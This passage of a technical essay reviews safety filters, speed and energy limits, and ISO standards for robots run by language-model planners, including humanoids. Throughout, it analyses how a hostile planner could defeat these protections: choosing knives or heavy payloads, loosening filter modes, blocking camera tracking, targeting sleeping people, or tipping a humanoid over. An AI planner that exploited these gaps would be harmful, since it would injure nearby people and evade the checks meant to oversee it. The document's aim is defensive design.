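The actions would become the commands the robot accepts, including which object to pick up, where to move it and how fast. Even a coarse list of 30 objects, 1,000 target points and 5 speeds gives 150,000 commands, and more than 10⁴¹ sequences of eight commands. The simulated person would have to bend, reach and rest a hand on things, since a command is dangerous only when someone is in the wrong place. An integrator would also have to supply the shape and weight of every object, which is difficult if the robot works with whatever people leave on the bench.

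The definition of an unsafe state would also need to be broader. The original search considered only force, so a slow movement with a knife would count as safe. A search over planner commands would have to include pressure and forbid any contact with a sharp object. It would need separate calculations for trapped body parts and for the effective mass in each pose. It would have to leave out repeated and lasting contact until limits for them exist.

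The integrator would also have to decide whether to include the language model in the search. Including it would show which commands the model produces for particular instructions and scenes, which helps find ordinary mistakes. But Huck and colleagues assumed that the robot system always reacts the same way to the same human action. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so the search would need many repetitions, and an update to the model could invalidate the results.

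For an adversarial planner, it is better to leave the model out of the test and search every command the robot accepts, because the result then holds whichever model sends the commands. But there are more possibilities to search, and an attacker may keep searching after the integrator has stopped. Huck and colleagues emphasise that their method can find hazards but cannot guarantee that a cell is safe, and that a person still has to judge whether each hazard is realistic. The search is most useful for deciding which objects, zones and speeds the planner should not be allowed to choose.

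The table lists each condition, who sets it when a planner chooses the task, and whether power and force limiting still caps the harm.

| Condition | Who sets it | Whether the cap survives |
|---|---|---|
| Contact surface | The planner, from the objects the gripper can hold | Not for sharp objects; for blunt ones, only if the integrator has tested them |
| Room to recoil | The cell's layout, the person's position and the planner's choice of target | Only at the trapped-contact speed, with an arm that stops pushing |
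| Payload | The planner, up to the gripper's lifting capacity | Nearly intact for a free hand; elsewhere, only at a speed set for the heaviest load |
| Pose | The planner, within the limits on joints and workspace | Nearly intact for a free hand; elsewhere, only if those limits exclude near-singular poses |
| Body region | The planner and the person's posture | Only at the speed for the face, and not for the eyes |
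| Repetition and duration | The planner, until a stop that it cannot reset | Unknown, because no limits exist for either |

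## Limits enforced whatever the planner commands

Power and force limiting (PFL) works with a bad planner only if something other than the planner applies the limits to every command. The simplest method is a single speed limit low enough for the worst case. The alternatives use a safety filter, software between the planner and the motors that changes or stops any command that would break a stated limit. A filter lets the robot move faster when nobody is at risk, but it needs more information about the people, the robot and the surroundings, some of which a planner may be able to falsify.

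### A fixed worst-case speed

The integrator calculates the speed limit once, from the arm's effective mass and the tissue values for the most sensitive body region, and stores it. The safety system stops the arm if any command would take the tool past that limit, and it doesn't need a camera or information about the task.

For the bare Panda, this means the face limits of 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the face may also be trapped. Zanella and colleagues compared these speeds with those an ideal system could allow if its inputs included the body part the arm might hit, the fact that this part could recoil, and the arm's effective mass in every pose.

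| Body region | Average speed under the ideal system (m/s) | Share left at 0.15 m/s | Share left at 0.10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 0.28 | 54% | 35% |
| Face | 0.22 | 70% | 46% |
| Neck | 1.62 | 9% | 6% |
| Back and shoulders | 1.77 | 9% | 6% |
| Chest | 1.55 | 10% | 6% |
| Abdomen | 1.74 | 9% | 6% |
| Pelvis | 1.80 | 8% | 6% |
| Upper arms and elbows | 1.68 | 9% | 6% |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.69 | 9% | 6% |
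| Hands and fingers | 2.21 | 7% | 5% |
| Thighs and knees | 1.54 | 10% | 7% |
| Lower legs | 0.83 | 18% | 12% |

A robot that mostly works near hands and forearms therefore loses more than 90% of its possible speed to protect a face that may never come near it. This loss is slightly overstated for the hand, because the published hand speed is too high. With ISO's force limit, the arm would keep about 10% and 7% of its possible speed. The ideal speeds are also averages over many poses and directions, so they can be used to estimate the speed lost to caution but not as safe limits.

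A less strict speed cap can still allow contact that exceeds the force limits. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) report in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that the final draft of ISO 10218-2 has a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. They object that heavy robots exceed the force limits at that speed and that the mode suits only blunt surfaces. Even the light Panda robot exceeds the force limit for the face at 0.22 m/s.

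### A verified fallback

Thumm and colleagues built a filter called SARA shield, which lets the robot begin a movement only if the software has already checked a way to end it safely. Its inputs are the planner's goal, the joint measurements and the tracked position of each person's body parts. On their robot, it went through these steps about every 6 milliseconds:

1. Plan one short step towards the goal, followed by a complete stop along the same path.
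2. Calculate everywhere that each body part could be before the stop ends, assuming that no part moves faster than 1.6 m/s and allowing for errors and delays in the tracking.
3. Calculate everywhere that each section of the arm could be in the same period.
4. If the two regions overlap, check whether the arm's energy would be low enough for the contact that might occur.
5. Carry out the new step if it passes, and otherwise carry out the stop that passed in the previous cycle.

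The robot starts at rest and takes each step only after checking a stop that can follow it, so it always has a checked stop available. If stopping takes 0.3 seconds, a hand could travel 48 cm in that time. The arm can therefore move at full speed if the hand is farther from its stopping path than 48 cm plus an allowance for tracking errors.

The filter uses a map of fixed surfaces, such as the table, walls and floor, to tell trapped contact from free contact. Trapping is possible if a body part could touch the arm and one of these surfaces at the same time. The filter rules out trapping if the gap between arm and surface stays wider than the body part, or if every point on that section of the arm is moving away from the surface. It runs similar checks for pinching between two sections of the arm. When several body parts might touch, such as one hand resting on the other, it adds their thicknesses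 and applies the lowest of their limits.

The energy limits depend on the body part and the shape of the surface that touches it. For a hand, the limit is 0.49 joules with a blunt surface, whether or not the hand is trapped. With a narrow edge, it is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if it is trapped. An arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg reaches these limits at about 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10 m/s, respectively.

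Some of these limits are less strict than they appear. At the stiffness ISO assumes for a hand, 0.49 joules corresponds to a peak force of about 271 N, nearly twice what the stricter reading of ISO/TS 15066 allows for a trapped hand. The face limit of 0.11 joules corresponds to about 128 N, also nearly twice ISO's force limit. The limits for edges come from tests by Kirschner and colleagues that looked for skin damage, so a contact within those limits could still hurt. Using them for people also assumes that human skin resembles animal dew claws.

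To measure how much the protection slowed the robot, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tabletop jobs, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot stood still. They then simulated a robot moving back and forth across the same tabletop. The results table shows how much of its path the robot covered with a blunt gripper, compared with an unprotected robot.

| Method | Share of the path covered |
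|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 7% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact becomes possible | 59% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapped | 82% |
| SARA shield | 93% |

A speed cap of 0.10 m/s could have left as little as 15%. With a person working beside the real robot, SARA shield covered 94% of the path and the last-moment stop covered 56%. The gain from distinguishing trapped from free contact is hard to explain for the blunt gripper, because the published limits for blunt surfaces are the same for both.

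The researchers also drove the arm into a force-measuring instrument, testing four tool shapes with settings for five body parts, five times per combination. None of the 100 peaks exceeded its limit. They entered the simulated body part's position by hand, so the tests checked the energy limits but not the tracking. In about 145 further collisions with a free-swinging pendulum, the pendulum never gained more energy than the set limit. This is weaker evidence about the arm's own energy, because the arm may have kept part of it. SARA shield limits only the first impact. Relieving any lasting pressure required a separate reaction, which a force sensor on the gripper triggered within 100 milliseconds.

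Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, apply a similar filter to the output of a diffusion policy, a model that learns movements from human demonstrations and outputs several actions at a time. The filter joins those actions into one path and only slows or stops the arm along it, so it doesn't push the arm into positions unlike those in the demonstrations. The policy does not receive the arm's speed as an input, so slowing the arm doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs.

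In simulation, with an object moving across the table, the policy completed 91% of its tasks without the filter, 72% with the filter set to allow low-energy contact, and 69% with it set to avoid all contact from a moving arm. The researchers also ran the filter on a real robot that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and fed someone with a fork. ISO's pain limits do not cover a fork in the mouth, so safety during feeding depended on an energy limit chosen for that task.

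### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safety limit into a margin, h, which is positive while the robot is within the limit and zero at the limit. The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt + γ × h ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the command would change the margin, and γ sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. The larger the margin, the faster the robot may reduce it, and at the limit the robot may not reduce it at all. If the planner's command breaks the inequality, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest command that satisfies it.

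A speed limit is the simplest example. If the limit is 0.22 m/s and v is the current speed, the margin is h = 0.22 − v, and the inequality allows an acceleration of at most γ × (0.22 − v). With γ at 10 per second, an arm moving at 0.12 m/s may accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and an arm at 0.22 m/s may not accelerate at all.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built such a filter for speed and separation monitoring, so it does not limit the force of a contact. Its margin is

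h = d_min − C

where d_min is the smallest distance the filter predicts between robot and person if the robot braked now, and C is the distance it must preserve, 25 cm in the tests. Suppose the robot and a person are one metre apart, the robot approaches at 0.5 m/s and the person at a steady 1 m/s. With the reaction time and braking rate from the tests, the robot travels another 12.5 cm before it stops, and the person covers 35 cm in the same time. The predicted distance is 52.5 cm, so the margin is 27.5 cm.

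The researchers compared two versions with a conventional method that slows the robot according to the current distance, simulating each for 15,000 seconds with the same recorded human movements. The conventional method finished 41 laps of a pick-and-place route. The version that could swerve freely finished 994 but reached only 63% of its target points and swung into the operator's workspace. The version that slowed down and stayed close to its path finished 789 and reached 93% of the points.

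On a real UR10e with camera tracking, the margin sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person approached quickly and the arm could not reverse in time. The safety guarantee holds only while the motors can deliver the acceleration that the inequality requires, although Parma and colleagues conclude that their method "mathematically guarantees safety". The software also failed to finish its calculation in time in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second, though repeating a command that is 2 milliseconds old should rarely matter.

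An earlier design by Ferraguti and colleagues (2020) used a barrier function to enforce ISO's speed limit for contact. A barrier can also limit kinetic energy, as in *ContactRL* (2025), which aimed to keep a learned policy's contact force below 50 N. But an energy limit bounds force only if the stiffness of the contact is known. In ISO's model, 0.017 joules produces 50 N against a trapped hand but about 71 N against a trapped skull, which is twice as stiff.

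Limiting force after contact begins is harder. Zhang and colleagues' survey of contact tasks explains that the equations of motion change abruptly when an arm goes from free movement to impact, and again if it begins to slide, so a single barrier function often stops being valid. A designer may need a separate function for each phase and a reliable way to detect which phase the arm is in.

Barrier filters can also make a learned policy fail at its tasks. In simulations by Römer and colleagues, a barrier filter cut the diffusion policy's average success rate from 91% to 4%. They attribute the drop mainly to such filters pushing the arm into positions that the policy never saw in training. This matters for safety as well as productivity, because a manufacturer would be tempted to loosen a filter that makes nearly every task fail.

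### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a running account, kept in software, of the energy that the controller may still put into the arm. Driving the arm forward draws energy from the tank, and braking returns it. While nothing touches the arm, its kinetic energy E and the tank's energy T add up to a constant. If the software never lets T fall below a small reserve ε, then

E ≤ E₀ + T₀ − ε

where E₀ and T₀ are the starting values. The integrator sets the cap on the arm's kinetic energy by choosing how full the tank is at the start.

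In the version by Benzi and colleagues, the software takes the force the controller wants to apply, F, and multiplies it by a factor α between 0 and 1. It picks the largest α that satisfies

T − α × F × v × τ ≥ ε

where v is the arm's speed in the direction of the force and τ is the length of one control cycle. A force of 100 N on an arm moving at 0.3 m/s uses 0.03 joules in one millisecond. If the tank has only 0.02 joules above its reserve, the software scales the force down to about 67 N. The arm still pushes in the intended direction, which matters for industrial tasks.

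This method does not need an accurate model of the arm's mass, because it counts the work the controller does. The energy limit can also change depending on which body part is nearest. Benzi and colleagues tested the design only in simulation.

A person who pushes the arm along adds energy that did not come from the tank, so the software removes any excess by damping the movement. When a collision slows the arm, the design adds the lost energy back to the tank so that the robot can carry on working. This keeps the arm's kinetic energy below the cap but does not limit the total energy that goes into a person. According to the equations, the energy used to squeeze a trapped hand returns to the tank, and the controller can use it to squeeze harder. If that energy were not returned, the tank would also limit how hard the arm could squeeze, at least for tissue of known stiffness.

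Many designers use tanks to prove that a robot is passive, meaning that it cannot generate an unlimited amount of energy. Passivity keeps the robot stable when it touches something unknown, but Zanella and colleagues warn that people often mistake it for safety. A robot stays passive with any finite amount of energy in the tank, and the tank does nothing until it is nearly empty. With 10 joules in the tank, the proof of passivity would still hold, but the Panda's 5.545 kg could reach 1.9 m/s and, in the collision model, hit a free face with more than 800 N.

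A low energy cap also does not limit how fast the energy arrives. Half a joule is a gentle push when delivered over half a second but a blow when delivered over 10 milliseconds. Some designs therefore add a software valve that limits power, the rate at which energy leaves the tank. Zanella and colleagues describe one recent design that can tightly limit either energy or power, but not both at once, which makes it difficult to show that the robot meets ISO's limits.

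### Premises that a hostile planner can break

Each guarantee holds only while certain facts are true. The planner can change what the arm carries and where things are, but not the stiffness of human tissue or the weight of the arm. The software's values for stiffness and weight may still be wrong for other reasons.

| Design | What the guarantee rests on | What a hostile planner can make false |
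|---|---|---|
| Fixed worst-case speed | Tissue values for the face, effective mass, a blunt surface, an arm that stops pushing | Surface, payload and, without suitable joint limits, pose |
| Verified fallback | Human tracking, a top human speed, a map of fixed surfaces, a robot model, tool shape and payload, tissue values | Tool, payload, map and possibly tracking |
| Barrier function for distance | Human tracking, a robot model, enough braking power | Tracking and, with a heavy load, braking |
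| Barrier function for contact | The same, plus tool shape, payload and tissue values | Tool, payload and possibly tracking |
| Energy tank | Measured speeds and forces, tissue stiffness, a blunt surface, human tracking if the limit varies by body part | Surface and possibly tracking |

If the robot picks up a knife, no design in the table that permits contact reliably protects people unless something independent of the planner identifies the tool. SARA shield has limits for edges, but it applies them only if it is set to treat the gripper as holding one. An integrator can always assume the sharpest shape, which reduces speed only slightly when most contacts are free. Thumm and colleagues found almost the same overall speed with sharp tools as with blunt ones. This assumption would still not cover every blade, because their limits apply only to the edges that Kirschner and colleagues tested.

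A crate set down beside someone's arm, as in the earlier example, also invalidates the map. The filter then treats a trapped contact as free and applies a limit that may be almost 19 times too high for an edge. Treating every contact as trapped avoids this error. In the simulations it lowered the share of the path covered from 93% to 82%, a small loss if the planner may be hostile.

Tracking can fail if the robot blocks the camera's view, for example by holding up a large panel. When a person drops out of view, the filter should slow or stop the robot as though that person could be anywhere within reach. Several cameras placed where the arm cannot cover them would make a blocked view less likely. A fixed worst-case speed avoids the problem because it does not depend on tracking.

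The most direct weakness arises when the planner chooses the filter's settings. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model control over a robot whose safety controller had three modes. One stopped the arm before any contact, one allowed slow contact and one made the arm yield when pushed. The model chose the mode and a preset for the speed and stiffness limits, from "beginner" to "expert", based on the user's request. In a trial with 18 people, 94% preferred this system to a simpler one.

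That arrangement suits a helpful planner, but a hostile one could select the contact mode and the expert settings for a nervous newcomer, and every command would still pass the filter. An integrator can keep most of the benefit by letting the planner request stricter settings but not looser ones.

The same problem can arise when a filter ignores certain objects. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter called VLPSA, which builds its barrier functions while the robot works and removes objects from its obstacle map when the robot is about to pick them up or place them. A filter needs some exemption like this for the robot to grasp anything. But if the planner chooses the target, it also determines which object the filter stops protecting, so the filter needs its own check that the target is not a person's hand.

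### Use beneath learned planners, and certification

Researchers have run most of these designs beneath learned policies. The verified fallback has worked under a diffusion policy on a real robot, and its algorithm is also written for vision-language-action models. Text2Interaction placed a language model above a related controller. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) lists barrier filters for vision-language-action models that prevent collisions or enforce rules about the meaning of a scene, but these do not limit contact force. Zanella and colleagues cite a learned controller that worked within an energy tank. The policies in the experiments described above were pursuing their assigned tasks, so the results show how a filter handles mistakes but not how it handles a planner that searches for gaps in it.

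None of the filters has a reported safety certificate. Thumm and colleagues call SARA shield "certifiable" because it relies on formal proofs and allows for delays and measurement errors. For certification, the whole chain, including the tracking system, the computer and the map, would have to meet the reliability that ISO requires of a safety function. Parma and colleagues ran their barrier filter in Python on a desktop processor. They report that certified sensors for tracking people are beginning to reach the market, which would supply one of the missing parts.

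The fixed speed differs because robot makers already build speed limits as safety functions. An integrator could run an uncertified filter beneath such a limit, where the filter could only slow the robot further and a fault in it could not raise the speed above the limit. But if the integrator used the filter to justify running the robot faster, people's safety would depend on the filter.

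## Humanoids, homes and people the studies left out

The protections described so far assume an arm on a fixed base beside adult workers. Developers are now putting language-driven planners on robots that walk, such as the Fraunhofer IPA humanoid that took spoken commands. Some of these robots are meant for homes. Figure AI, an American start-up, forecasts more than 200,000 of its humanoids in factories and homes by 2029, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*. The law firm DDG describes the company's control system, Helix AI, as designed to learn from demonstrations and adapt to situations that nobody defined in advance.

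### Where ISO 10218 does not apply

ISO 10218-2:2025 excludes service robots that the public can reach, household products, healthcare, and robots that lift or carry people (ISO, 2025). It also doesn't cover hazards that arise when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform, or when the public or non-working adults have access. Part 1 also excludes any use where "the public, all ages or non-working adults have access".

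An arm can therefore comply with the standard during a shift and fall outside its scope on a factory open day, even with the same settings. The maker of a household robot may use the pain-onset limits from Annex M, but cannot claim compliance with ISO 10218 for a use the standard excludes.

Part 2 also leaves out loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid. A factory can keep most of its robots away from these, but a household robot that cooks will have to carry hot oil.

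### Children, older people and people with illness

The evidence is limited in much the same way as the standard. In the Magdeburg pain study, Behrens and colleagues accepted only people aged 16 to 67 and used a medical check to exclude anyone whose existing conditions might cause complications or bias the results. Lucas and colleagues screened their subjects with a blood count and an electrocardiogram, and turned away applicants with clotting disorders or past injuries. These precautions protected the volunteers but left the studies with no data on people who bruise or bleed unusually easily.

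The evidence on age is mixed. Lucas and colleagues cite several studies in which older people felt pain at lower pressures. In the Mainz study, however, age made little difference, and in one of the Korean studies men over 30 tolerated more pressure than younger men. The pressure at which people feel pain may fall mostly after working age, which none of these studies covered. If it does, contact at ISO's limits would hurt a larger share of retired people than of workers. Bones also weaken and skin thins in old age, so the load needed to cause injury probably falls too, but nobody has measured whether the margin between pain and injury shrinks.

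For children, even the inputs to the collision model are wrong, because ISO's effective masses describe adults. A child's hand weighs less than the 0.6 kg ISO uses, so a robot would push it aside more easily and the predicted force would be lower. But ISO has set no force limit for children. Crash researchers have tested the strength of children's ribs and chests, and child crash-test dummies have chest injury criteria, but these concern serious injury rather than pain. Because children are shorter, an arm moving at the level of an adult's forearm may also be level with a small child's face, and ISO's limit for a blow drops from 320 N on the forearm to 65 N on the face.

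In July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm at a tournament in Moscow gripped a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, confirmed the fracture to the news agency TASS. Another Russian chess official, an interested party, blamed the boy for moving before the robot had finished its own move. Press reports gave no figure for the gripping force, so it is unclear whether the robot exceeded a limit set for adults. The accident does show that a rule such as "wait for the robot" protects a child poorly, and anyone assessing that application should have expected a seven-year-old to reach out too soon.

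### When pain gives no warning

Pain protects people under power and force limiting (PFL) because it is supposed to start at a lower load than injury does, and because it prompts the person to pull away or call for help.

A robot held to 140 N presses no harder on a hand numbed by diabetes than on a healthy one, because the limit does not depend on the person feeling anything. But the margin between the limit and injury may not be the same, because the estimate that injury begins at three times the pain-onset limit comes from healthy arms and hands. Even for healthy people, Lucas and colleagues write that the link between the onset of pain and the onset of injury is not fully explained.

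Pain can't make a paralysed or sedated person pull away. A baby may cry without anyone knowing why, and a person with advanced dementia may be unable to say what hurts. ISO's limits for lasting pressure don't restrict how long it lasts, so a care robot could lean on such a patient for an hour without exceeding them. Nurses turn immobile patients every few hours because the pressure of a mattress alone can damage skin, even though it is far below every limit in ISO's table.

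To protect these people, a designer would need to limit how long contact can last and have the robot release the person without waiting for a complaint. These measures are more urgent if the planner is hostile, because it could use the camera to pick out someone who is asleep.

### The energy of a falling robot

A standing robot can release energy just by falling over, which ISO's collision model does not consider. Take a robot 1.7 m tall with a mass of 60 kg, and treat it as a uniform rod that tips about its feet. Its centre of mass starts 0.85 m above the floor. By the time the robot lies flat, gravity has released

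E = m × g × h = 60 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 500 joules

Under the collision model, the most energy a body region may absorb is F_max² / (2k), where F_max is the force limit for that region and k is the stiffness of its tissue. The table gives this energy for someone who can recoil, using the force limit for a brief impact, and for someone lying on the floor, using the limit for sustained pressure.

| Body region | Free to recoil (J) | Against the floor (J) | 500 J as a multiple of the floor value |
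|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvis | 2.6 | 0.65 | 770 |
| Abdomen | 2.4 | 0.61 | 830 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.39 | 1,300 |
| Hands and fingers | 0.52 | 0.13 | 3,800 |
| Skull and forehead | 0.056 | 0.056 | 8,900 |
| Face | 0.028 | 0.028 | 18,000 |

A person would not absorb all 500 joules, because the floor and the robot's joints and covers would absorb some of the energy. But even 1% of it, 5 joules, exceeds every value in the table and the 3.2 joules at which Desmoulin and Anderson put the chance of a bruised limb at 50%.

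The robot does not have to fall all the way. After it has tipped by an angle θ, it has released m × g × h × (1 − cos θ). Suppose that a part of its body 1.3 m above its feet then hits a standing person's chest. The effective mass of a tipping rod of length L at a distance r from its feet is

m_R = m × L² / (3 × r²)

or about 34 kg here. With ISO's values for the chest, the force reaches the 280 N limit if the robot has tipped by only about 6 degrees. At 30 degrees, the model predicts about 1,340 N.

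After the impact, the robot's weight keeps pressing on the person. A 60 kg robot weighs about 590 N, while ISO's limits for sustained force range from 65 to 220 N. Even if the floor supports half the weight, the remaining 295 N exceeds all of these limits.

### Why cutting the power does not help

When a fixed arm exceeds a limit, its safety system can cut the power and let the brakes hold the joints. A two-legged robot, however, needs power to stay upright. If the brakes lock its joints in mid-step, it topples, and if the joints go slack, it collapses. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a German safety guide to humanoids, lists an empty battery, faulty movements and loss of balance among the causes of falls.

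The robot would stop more safely if it crouched or sat down before switching off. That takes time, and it needs working motors, sensors and balancing software when one of them may have failed. An emergency stop on a fixed arm is reliable largely because it needs little of this.

Limits on motor force and power also don't cap the harm from a fall, because gravity supplies the energy. A hostile planner that controls where the robot walks and what it carries might tip it over deliberately, for example by sending it off a step or making it reach too far with a heavy load. The software that keeps the robot balanced would have to reject such commands.

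The simplest protection is distance, since a falling robot can hit someone at least as far away as the robot is tall. The 1.7 m robot takes a little over a second to reach the floor from a lean of 5 degrees. An alert adult may have time to step aside, but a patient in bed does not. A wheeled base wide and heavy enough to stay upright without power removes much of the problem, but a robot on wheels can't climb stairs.

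### Measured collisions with a humanoid

Fraunhofer IPA measured how hard a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid that is 1.32 m tall and weighs 35 kg, hits with its hand. When the robot moved its hand about 30 cm in 0.7 seconds, it struck the measuring instrument with about 190 N downwards, 140 N forwards and 130 N sideways. Halving the time for the downward movement raised the force to about 500 N, more than two and a half times as much, whereas the collision model predicts a doubling.

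The team also had the robot walk into the instrument at about 1 m/s. Each figure is the average peak from at least three trials.

| Part of the robot that struck | Peak force (N) |
|---|---|
| Abdomen | 530 |
| Chest | 510 |
| Hip | 480 |
| Back | 480 |
| Knee | 420 |
| Shoulder | 380 |
| Elbow, two directions | 170 and 340 |
| Hand | 220 |

Fraunhofer IPA concludes that collisions can far exceed ISO's pain-onset limits, but whether they do depends on which body part the robot hits. The instrument's spring had a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the value ISO gives for a hand or face. An abdomen is much softer, at 10 N/mm. If the mass involved stays the same, the model scales the highest reading from 530 N down to about 190 N for an abdomen. This is within the 220 N limit for a blow, but well above the 110 N limit for someone with their back to a wall.

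The readings need no such correction for a face. The robot's chest is roughly level with the face of a child of four or five, and 510 N is almost eight times ISO's adult limit for the face. A head free to recoil would receive less force, but probably still more than that limit.

The results also show that a walking robot does not collide as a single rigid block. In the model, a rigid 35 kg mass moving at 1 m/s would strike a fixed instrument with about 1,620 N, three times the highest force measured. The robot's joints probably gave way on impact. ISO's formula therefore seems to overstate the force when this robot bumps into someone, and it does not cover falls.

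Fraunhofer IPA expects lighter collisions with the G1 to cause injuries that heal, but warns of irreversible injuries from larger humanoids. According to its guide, humanoids currently have no certified safety functions like those of collaborative arms. Denying the planner access to the safety settings achieves little if none of those settings are safety-rated. The worst case then depends on what the motors can do, unless the robot's ordinary software limits them.

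### The lawsuit against Figure AI

One issue in a lawsuit against Figure AI is what a larger humanoid's motors can do. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

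Gruendel alleges that impact tests on a model called F.02 produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). He also describes a malfunction in which a robot gouged a steel refrigerator door. Robotics & Automation News reports that the gash was three-quarters of an inch deep, while Thubron reports a quarter of an inch.

Figure AI says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove his allegations in court. He has asked for a jury trial, and no outlet appears to have reported a ruling. The press accounts don't give the force in newtons, the speed or the shape of the contact surface, so readers can't compare the alleged result with ISO's limits.

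Even if the allegation is true, the robot's power does not by itself show that it is unsafe. Many industrial arms could break a skull, and integrators rely on fences or safety functions to prevent that. It would be more useful for a court or regulator to ask what would have stopped the robot from using that force near a person, and whether that safeguard would still have worked if the planner had commanded the blow.

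### Standards in preparation

No published ISO standard was written for industrial robots that have to balance. According to the project proposal on BSI's website, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, does not apply to industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text, and Fraunhofer IPA expects publication in 2028. The draft covers legged, wheeled and other robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". A second part, on integrating these robots into applications, will follow. ISO's public summary contains no contact limits.

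The new standard will not cover homes, because it applies only to workplaces where the public has restricted access or none. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator, so a humanoid that is covered when planning software steers it could be excluded when a person steers it remotely.

Household robots come under ISO 13482 instead. A revised edition, which will replace the 2014 edition, is in the approval phase as a final draft. The contents page of the 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, lists sections on collisions, physical contact, instability after a collision, force control, and autonomous decisions and actions. None of the titles of its nine technical annexes mentions contact limits, so the draft has no obvious counterpart to Annex M. Any force or pressure values would have to be in the sections on collisions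 and contact. Two further annexes relate the draft to the EU's current Machinery Directive and to the regulation that replaces it, which suggests that manufacturers may eventually be able to use the standard to show compliance in Europe.

Fraunhofer IPA considers ISO 13482 applicable to humanoids outside industry, but sees a problem with its requirement that the robot's design ensure stability under all circumstances. A robot that falls when its battery runs out cannot meet this requirement. Until the new standards are published, the guide advises manufacturers to draw on the existing ones and document which requirements they have adopted.
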